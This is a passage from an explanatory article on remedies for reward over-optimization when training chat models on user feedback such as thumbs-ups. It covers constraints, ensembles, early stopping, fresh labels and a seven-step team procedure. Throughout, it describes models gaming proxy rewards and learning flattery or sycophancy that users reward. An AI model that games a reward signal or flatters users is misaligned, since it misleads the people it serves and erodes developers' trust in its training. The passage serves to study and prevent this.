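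Developers can also apply the constraint to the signal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer first trains a model too far on purpose and notes the proxy score at which true quality peaked. The developer then trains the real model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the starting model, with no reward for exceeding the score. This requires an extra training run and a trustworthy measure of quality to locate the peak. The 2025 paper used a gold reward model as that measure, and Moskovitz and colleagues used rule-based rewards. A chatbot company would need people's judgements at many points during that run.

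An average can also hide a serious fault. If 3% of responses contain a needless goodbye that lowers each one's helpfulness score by a full point, the average falls by only 0.03, which the constraint in the example would allow. Crediting hearts only when helpfulness is high, as Han and colleagues suggest, could prevent this if the condition applies to each response. A response with a needless goodbye would then get no credit for hearts, provided the helpfulness model marks it down for the goodbye.

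### Several reward models, early stopping and fresh labels

Another way to limit a proxy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. For example, five models might score two responses like this:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.60, 0.58, 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Strange answer | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85, 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

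A policy rewarded on the average would learn to give the strange answer, but one rewarded on the lowest score would not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce overoptimization in experiments like those of Gao and colleagues that use a gold reward model as the judge.

Ensembles are less promising for user signals, because models trained on the same signal share its bias. If each model's error has a variance of *s*² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* models has an error variance of

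$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

If the correlation between reward models' errors is ρ = 0.8, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 16%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 20%. If users reward flattery, all five models will learn to give it high scores, so taking the lowest of the five scores won't help. Combining a thumbs-up classifier with a model trained on annotators' choices should work better, since their errors are less correlated.

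*InfoRM* (2024) addresses the problem within a single reward model by training it to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. It also derives a warning indicator from the model's internal representation of responses, and a developer could use this indicator to decide when to stop training. But flattery is relevant to the preferences users express through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the reward model would probably keep information about it.

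Early stopping needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. A developer can save copies of the model during training and ask people to compare each with the starting model, without telling them which is which. If people prefer the new model only 45% of the time, it takes about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The comparisons also need to cover the conversations where harm is likely, because people can prefer flattering responses in quick comparisons too.

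Fresh labels correct a different error, which is a reward model's misjudgement of answers that were rare in its training data. Suppose it overrates a type of answer that made up only 200 of the 10,000 labelled responses it learned from. If training against that reward model raises the share to 50%, the next 10,000 labels will include 5,000 examples, and a new reward model can learn that people dislike them. Cursor and Meta's character team both collect new data as their models change. But if people like an answer that harms them, fresh labels will only confirm the mistake. They also come from people who still use the product, so the views of anyone the new style drove away gradually disappear from the data.

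The evidence for all these remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Who judged the results |
|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | 200 people in an invented shop |
| Predicting a delayed outcome | Spotify listeners in live tests |
| Rewarding medium-term behaviour | Users of a recommendation platform in live tests |
| Small weight on the signal | Users of Meta AI in a live test |
| Constraints in place of weights | Rule-based rewards and a gold reward model |
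| Ensembles | A gold reward model |
| Early stopping | A gold reward model, though Meta's win-rate ceiling is a similar rule for a live product |
| Fresh labels | Users of live products, but together with many other changes |

The live tests measured engagement or hearts, so a chatbot developer can't learn from them whether a remedy improved people's later judgement. Constraints are still worth trying, because they require the developer to state how much loss is acceptable and are easy to remove. Ensembles take more compute and do little to reduce the bias in a user signal.

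### A procedure for a team

A team can combine these methods with the tests from earlier sections. Suppose it runs a general assistant and is considering the thumbs-up as a training signal.

1. **Name the outcome.** The team writes down what it wants the thumbs-up to stand for, when it can measure this and which measure wins if two disagree. It might choose retention for routine decisions and follow-up questions after a month for advice on health, money and relationships. The warning sign is that nobody can describe a plausible case in which thumbs-ups rise and the outcome gets worse. The team has then probably started to treat the signal as the outcome.

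2. **Shortlist signals with different weaknesses.** The thumbs-up might go on the list with corrections and a survey of randomly chosen responses. For each, the team compares the marked responses with the rest, looking at their wording, their place in the conversation and who left the marks. It should worry if most marks come from a few users or at the end of conversations.

3. **Test the signals on logs, then on past experiments.** Logs are good enough to discard a signal that doesn't predict the outcome at all. To keep one, the team needs A/B tests of similar changes, with the signal and the outcome measured on different users. It also needs to know whether the signal can rank several responses to the same prompt. A bad sign is a correlation that disappears when the team removes one or two experiments, or when it compares only users who were equally active beforehand.

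4. **Choose the weakest use that is enough.** The team first uses the signal to compare finished models, then to filter training data, and only then as a reward, with a constraint on quality. It moves on only if the weaker use leaves a problem that users actually have. If the main argument for the next step is that thumbs-ups haven't risen enough, the signal has become the goal.

5. **Set the stopping rules before training.** These might be a minimum score in blind comparisons, a maximum rate of sycophantic answers, and limits on changes in farewells, clarifying questions and length. The team should allow for repeated checks. Ten independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce at least one 40% of the time, so a team that ignores this will soon learn to dismiss alarms. It can demand stronger evidence at each check, or confirm an alarm on new data. The sign of trouble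 here is a proposal to relax a limit after the model has crossed it.

6. **Keep a long-running holdout.** A random group of users gets models with every other improvement but without the reward for thumbs-ups. This means training a second model for each release, so the team may do it only for large changes. If half of users normally stay, a holdout of a million people can detect a change in retention of about 0.14 percentage points, and one of 10,000 can detect about 1.4 points, provided the main group is much larger. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms run some tests of single features for three months or more. They also describe a Pinterest test in which the effect on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. The team should watch for an early gain that keeps shrinking, and for follow-up answers that get worse while retention holds steady.

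7. **Retest the correlation after training.** The team asks users of the old and new models how things turned out, but only about responses that had earned a thumbs-up. If 85% of these had worked out well under the old model and 75% do under the new one, a thumbs-up now means less than it did. It takes about 250 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. A correlation from before training is no substitute. Han and colleagues generally found that heart and helpfulness scores rose together, yet training on hearts lowered helpfulness. If the thumbs-up has lost much of its meaning, the team should stop rewarding it and return to the third step with data from the new model.
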